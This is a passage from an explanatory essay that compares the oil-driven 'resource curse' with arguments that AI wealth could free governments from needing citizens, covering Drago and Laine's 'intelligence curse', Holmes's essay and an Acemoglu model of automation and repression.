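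The evidence on repression is mixed. After the production peak, killings and torture by government agents did not change for about a decade, even as protests grew, and then fell sharply. Andersen and colleagues conclude that governments were either unable or unwilling to crack down. If they were unable because they had run out of money, that supports the repression effect, but the study does not establish which was the case. Cassidy found no significant effect of oil on purges, meaning the systematic jailing or execution of opponents, in the main analysis. In some alternative analyses that used more types of basin, oil did increase purges.

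Oil income also seems to protect autocratic regimes from being replaced by new dictatorships. Joseph Wright, Erica Frantz and Barbara Geddes studied 280 autocratic regimes between 1945 and 2010 and separated those that gave way to democracy from those that gave way to a new dictatorship. When a country's oil income rose, the risk of a new dictatorship fell. Lall's reanalysis found the same, along with weaker evidence that a transition to democracy also became less likely. Well-paid officers might stop a rival general from taking over, but low taxes on ordinary citizens would not obviously do so.

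Of the three effects, the modernization effect has the least support from later studies. If it were the main mechanism, oil should have held back democracy even when foreign companies owned the wells. Andersen and Ross found no sign of that, although they had few large producers to study. The post-peak changes also began within a few years, which is fast for a process that works through schooling and new kinds of jobs. Cassidy's estimate for manufacturing was negative but too imprecise to show that oil had held industry back.

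Ross's own account has moved in the same direction. *The Oil Curse* explains the effect through low taxes and high public spending, which help incumbents stay in office. In a 2022 study, Ross, Andersen and Hamang keep this argument and add that oil governments buy the loyalty of their armed forces, who then silence dissent. Their explanation does not include changes in education or work. Ross has also given up his broader claim about minerals. In 2001 he found that exports of other ores and metals harmed democracy at least as much as oil did, but Andersen and Ross report that later studies, including one of Ross's own, linked only oil to fewer democratic transitions.

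## Does the same reasoning apply to wealth produced by AI?

Since 2025, several writers have argued that AI could free governments and companies from depending on ordinary people, much as oil freed some governments from depending on taxpayers. The comparison is strongest for government revenue. It is weaker in other respects, because most oil states grew rich before their people had much bargaining power, while the AI argument is about people losing power they already have.

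### The intelligence curse

Drago and Laine (2025), in *The Intelligence Curse*, make the argument in most detail. They assume that companies will soon build AI that does most valuable work better than people can. From there the argument has four steps:

1. Companies replace workers with AI because it costs less, and competition forces their rivals to follow. Drago and Laine expect large office employers to stop hiring junior staff first, then lay off people further and further up. In their example, AI does a junior employee's work for $10,000 a year, at least 80 percent less than the employee costs.
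2. Income shifts from wages to the owners of AI and of the things it needs, such as land, energy and computer chips.
3. Governments collect their revenue from these companies instead of from workers.
4. Schools no longer pay for themselves by producing people who earn more and pay more tax, and companies no longer need good salaries to attract staff. Both stop investing in people, who have little money or leverage with which to object.

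Drago and Laine accept that culture and institutions can outweigh economic incentives, but they think incentives usually prevail in the long run because states compete. A country that taxed its AI companies to pay everyone a basic income might fall behind one that didn't. They take an example from research on how technology shapes states. Bronze was so scarce that only a small elite could carry weapons made of it, and that elite held power. Iron could equip whole armies of ordinary men, and power spread more widely.

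The law professor Stephen Holmes makes a weaker assumption in *The AI curse* (2026), an essay distributed by Project Syndicate. He argues that AI only has to make elites less dependent on people, not make people useless. Holmes points out that states once needed mass armies, and so needed some consent from the men who served in them. Cities built sewers partly because the diseases of the poor also infected the rich.

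Neither work builds on Ross's 2001 article. Holmes does not mention Ross, and Drago and Laine's chapter on the curse names him only in a passage they quote from Eibl and Hertog. Matching the two works' arguments to his three effects is therefore an interpretation.

Drago and Laine also use "resource curse" mainly to mean that resources leave people poor, which is a separate claim from Ross's. Their main example is the Democratic Republic of Congo, which has more than $24 trillion of untapped minerals and where 73.5 percent of people lived on less than $2.15 a day in 2024. But minerals still in the ground earn no rent, so this example is little evidence of what a government does with resource money.

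### Would governments stop needing taxpayers?

Judging by the figures in The Intelligence Curse, rich countries were far from depending on AI for revenue. In 2022, taxes on all companies brought in 11.5 percent of revenue in the average OECD country, and AI companies paid only part of that. Oil supplied about 30 percent of state revenue in Norway and 75 percent in Saudi Arabia, and mining about a third in the Democratic Republic of Congo. Drago and Laine suggest that the curse will be taking hold when other countries' revenues start to look like those of these three.

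Norway would meet that test, yet it is a stable democracy. The company share of revenue can also rise when companies pay nothing extra, a flaw the test shares with Ross's measure of oil dependence. Suppose a government collects 11.5 percent of its revenue from companies and the rest from other sources. If job losses halve the revenue from other sources, the company share rises to 21 percent, though the government is poorer and no more independent of its people. The rentier effect depends on whether AI revenue is large enough to pay for the government by itself.

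Even then, the taxation effect would work differently. In an oil state, the government doesn't tax people's incomes, and people who pay no tax are supposed to demand less of it. In the future Drago and Laine describe, people pay no tax because they have no wages, so they would probably demand more of their government. Holmes writes that "where there is no need, there is no leverage," and the danger is that the government could ignore these people because they could no longer hurt it by striking or refusing to pay tax.

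The argument about AI is closer to the history of early modern Europe than to Ross's account of the Gulf. If European monarchs granted representation because they needed their subjects' money, a government that stopped needing it might take representation back. But that history is disputed. The studies of oil are also mostly about whether autocracies become democratic, so they offer less evidence about whether established democracies become autocratic once they no longer need taxpayers.

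AI could produce something roughly like the group formation effect by weakening trade unions. This could happen without any government policy, because a strike has little force if the employer doesn't need the strikers. Other groups, such as churches, parties and residents' associations, do not get their strength from work and might survive.

### Would governments be generous or neglectful?

Ross expected rich governments to buy support, which he called the spending effect. Drago and Laine instead expect the intelligence curse to make governments cut public funding drastically, because spending on people no longer earns a return.

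Both patterns exist among oil states. Eibl and Hertog argue that autocrats build welfare states when they face a credible threat of revolt, an explanation Drago and Laine accept for the Gulf monarchies. But Drago and Laine give three reasons to doubt that this threat would protect people from an AI-rich government. The government would still have no economic reason to look after people. A government that had bought people off could later go back to repressing them. And AI surveillance might detect nearly every serious threat, while cheap autonomous drones could defeat an armed uprising, so the government would no longer have to fear a revolt.

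The first two reasons apply equally to oil, but the record of oil states is less bleak than those reasons suggest. Kuwait's rulers started sharing out oil money in the early 1950s, and the country still has a generous welfare state. The argument therefore depends mostly on the third reason, which is specific to AI. If it is right, autocrats could stop paying their citizens without much risk. Drago and Laine conclude that a country probably has to be a democracy already to escape the curse.

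Which prediction is correct may not matter for Ross's claim about democracy, because generous and neglectful oil states alike have stayed authoritarian. Holmes similarly argues that if most people lived on a stipend from AI wealth they neither owned nor governed, they could be comfortable and still have less political power than workers who earn wages, pay taxes and bargain. A generous AI state would avoid the poverty that Drago and Laine fear, but its people would depend on the government more than it depended on them.

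### When would repression cost less than generosity?

In Ross's repression effect, oil money pays for soldiers and police. *Automation and Repression* (Acemoglu, Gitmez and Shadmehr, 2026) gives a different reason to expect repression, which is that automation makes the peaceful alternative more expensive. The paper presents a mathematical model and, like the others, does not cite Ross.

The model has two groups, workers who live on wages and capitalists who own the machines. Workers can revolt, and a successful revolt costs the owners everything. Leaving out the direct costs of taking part, the chance that the regime survives is:

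chance of survival = wage ÷ (β × capital income per worker)

Here β measures how strong the incentive to revolt is. Automation reduces labor's share of income and raises capital's, so it makes a successful revolt more likely.

A government that acts only for the owners can respond by limiting automation. If it has no other tool, it maximizes the capital income owners can expect to keep, which is capital income multiplied by the chance of keeping it. Capital income cancels out, leaving total wages divided by β. The government therefore chooses the level of automation that maximizes total wages.

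The government can allow more automation if it also redistributes or represses. Redistribution means taxing income to pay for public services, which workers lose if they revolt. As wages shrink, keeping people loyal depends more on these services, so the best tax rate rises. Repression keeps the chance of a successful revolt low and constant, and it costs a fixed share of output however much of the economy is automated.

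An example with invented numbers shows how the choice can switch. Output is 100, β is 4, and workers value a dollar of public services as much as three dollars of wages. Repression costs 40 percent of output and leaves a 5 percent chance of a successful revolt.

| Capital's share of income | Best tax rate | Chance of survival with redistribution | Owners' expected income with redistribution | Owners' expected income with repression |
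|---|---|---|---|---|
| 40% | 38% | 94% | 23.4 | 0 |
| 60% | 42% | 63% | 21.6 | 19 |
| 80% | 46% | 47% | 20.1 | 38 |

In the second row, owners earn 60. With redistribution, they keep about 35 after tax and have a 63 percent chance of surviving, for an expected payoff of 21.6. With repression, they pay 40, keep 20 and have a 95 percent chance of surviving, for an expected payoff of 19. By the third row, repression is clearly better for them. The example holds output constant, but in the full model the government also chooses how much to automate, and it automates more when it represses.

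The model's economy can therefore start with redistribution and switch to repression as capital accumulates. Letting companies create new kinds of work for people does not change the switching point. Acemoglu and colleagues add that AI surveillance could make repression cheaper, which would make the switch happen earlier.

The result fails if the threat of revolt is weak, because a little redistribution is then enough to keep owners safe. It also fails if repression is very expensive. In the invented example, repression would have to cost more than about 80 percent of output for owners to prefer redistribution in a fully automated economy.

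The model has a different problem when repression costs little. If repression cost 5 percent of output, owners would prefer it even in the first row, because their expected income would be 33 instead of 23. Most governments spend much closer to 5 percent than to 40 percent of output on soldiers and police, so either repression has large indirect costs, such as lost production, or something outside the model restrains owners.

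Acemoglu and colleagues also consider a country that starts as a democracy. Workers are the majority and set the highest tax rate they can enforce. Owners can instead overthrow the government and repress workers, at the same cost as before. With the invented costs above, owners in a fully automated economy would gain from a coup if the democracy taxed them at more than 43 percent. This assumes that owners can act together and that their coup would succeed, which are the hardest things to achieve in overthrowing a democracy.

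The paper offers no statistical test, and its historical examples had different outcomes. When Mexican miners feared that machines would replace them, the state responded with repression. During the coal strikes of 1902 and 1943, US authorities found new ways to compensate the workers. The model gives a reason why repression might become more attractive, but it cannot be used to estimate how likely any real government is to choose it.

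### What would happen to an educated workforce?

The modernization effect applies least well to AI. Ross argued that oil states grew rich without developing the specialized workforce that gives people bargaining power elsewhere, but other rich countries already have such a workforce. Drago and Laine describe how technology companies competed for programmers with high salaries, stock options and free meals, and they expect AI to end that leverage.

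Unemployed graduates whose skills had lost their market value would still know how to communicate and organize, unlike people who never learned, and they might use those abilities against the government. Aina Gallego and Thomas Kurer, in a 2022 review that Acemoglu and colleagues quote, found that people who lose out to new technology tend to turn against the political status quo. These people could push for reform, or they could support leaders who weaken democracy.

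The comparison is closer over a longer period. If governments stopped paying for education, as Drago and Laine predict, later generations would lack both skills and jobs. But studies of oil support the modernization effect less than the other two, so oil provides little evidence for this part of the AI argument.

### Where AI differs from oil

An oil well can earn money for decades with few employees, but AI companies have to compete with one another and keep paying for chips, data centers and research. If competition pushes their prices down to their costs, there is no rent for a government to tax. A government that drove away investors and engineers could also lose its AI industry quickly.

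Drago and Laine would answer that competition decides which owners receive the income, and workers get none of it either way. If AI companies earn less, the owners of land, energy and computing power may earn more. This reply is incomplete, because competition also lowers prices, which helps anyone who still has money to spend. The need for engineers might not last if AI takes over the research. Drago and Laine add that AI can't run out as oil can, so governments would never have to rebuild a tax base that depends on people. Oil states tended to become more democratic after their production peaked, and AI might bring no such peak. Revenue from AI could still fall for other reasons, such as a rival country developing better systems.

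AI also differs from oil in who buys it. Oil states sell mainly to foreigners, so they depend little on customers at home. AI companies sell to businesses whose own customers are often ordinary people, who need incomes to keep buying. Holmes replies that exports, government purchases, credit or payments to households could keep up demand. Drago and Laine go further, suggesting that much of the economy could consist of companies and governments trading with one another. Either is possible in principle, but payments to households would require a government willing to make them.

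A more serious difficulty is that the money from AI goes first to private companies, as oil rents did before the 1970s. If Andersen and Ross are right that the political resource curse began only with nationalization, AI profits would not have the same effect unless governments managed to collect them. According to the Climate and Community Institute, a campaign group, Microsoft, Meta and Alphabet avoided $50 billion in US federal taxes in 2025.

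One reply is that AI companies are easier to tax than the old oil companies were, because many have their headquarters, staff and data centers in the country that taxes them. Another is that private wealth can threaten democracy without passing through the treasury. In the model of automation and repression, the government acts for the owners. This worry may be sound, but it is about rich citizens capturing a government, while Ross's theory is about a government that grows rich and independent of its citizens. The evidence on oil supports Ross's theory much more directly.

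The distinction also affects the proposed remedies. Holmes wants the public to have a claim on the gains from automation, through taxes and democratic control of the infrastructure that AI uses. This would send more of the money from AI through the government, as nationalization did with oil. That could work where voters can still remove their leaders, as it has in Norway, but in an autocracy it could give the ruler the independent income that Ross warned about.

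Strong institutions are another reason to doubt that AI wealth would weaken democracy. Drago and Laine themselves cite research by Tania Masi and Roberto Ricciuti, who found that most countries became less democratic after discovering oil, but that those with relatively high levels of democracy did not. The United States and other democracies with AI industries had elections, courts and a free press long before AI. This objection does not apply to China, the other leading AI power, which is already an autocracy.

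Norway is also an imperfect guide to how AI might affect democracies. Norwegians kept working and paying taxes after the country found oil, and by Drago and Laine's figures, about 70 percent of state revenue still comes from sources other than oil. AI could remove the jobs and taxes that may have helped keep Norway's institutions strong. The history of oil cannot show whether elections and courts can last without that support, because oil has never replaced most of the workers in an established democracy.

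The last difference makes AI look more dangerous than oil. Oil money can pay soldiers and officials but cannot replace them. An oil-rich ruler still has to keep an army loyal, and soldiers can refuse to fire on a crowd. Drago and Laine expect AI and robots to take over much of the work of soldiers and officials, which would remove a limit that even the richest oil states face. But this requires machines that can do the physical work and reliably obey the ruler. Whoever builds and maintains them would also have power over the government, so a ruler might come to depend on a few engineers or companies instead of many soldiers.

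For now, AI also depends on the public in ways that do not involve jobs. Data centers need land, water, electricity and often local permission. In a March 2026 Gallup survey that Holmes cites, 71 percent of Americans opposed building a data center in their area, and 48 percent strongly opposed it. Holmes sees this as bargaining power that governments can take away by seizing land through eminent domain, overriding local planning rules or using emergency powers over the electricity grid.
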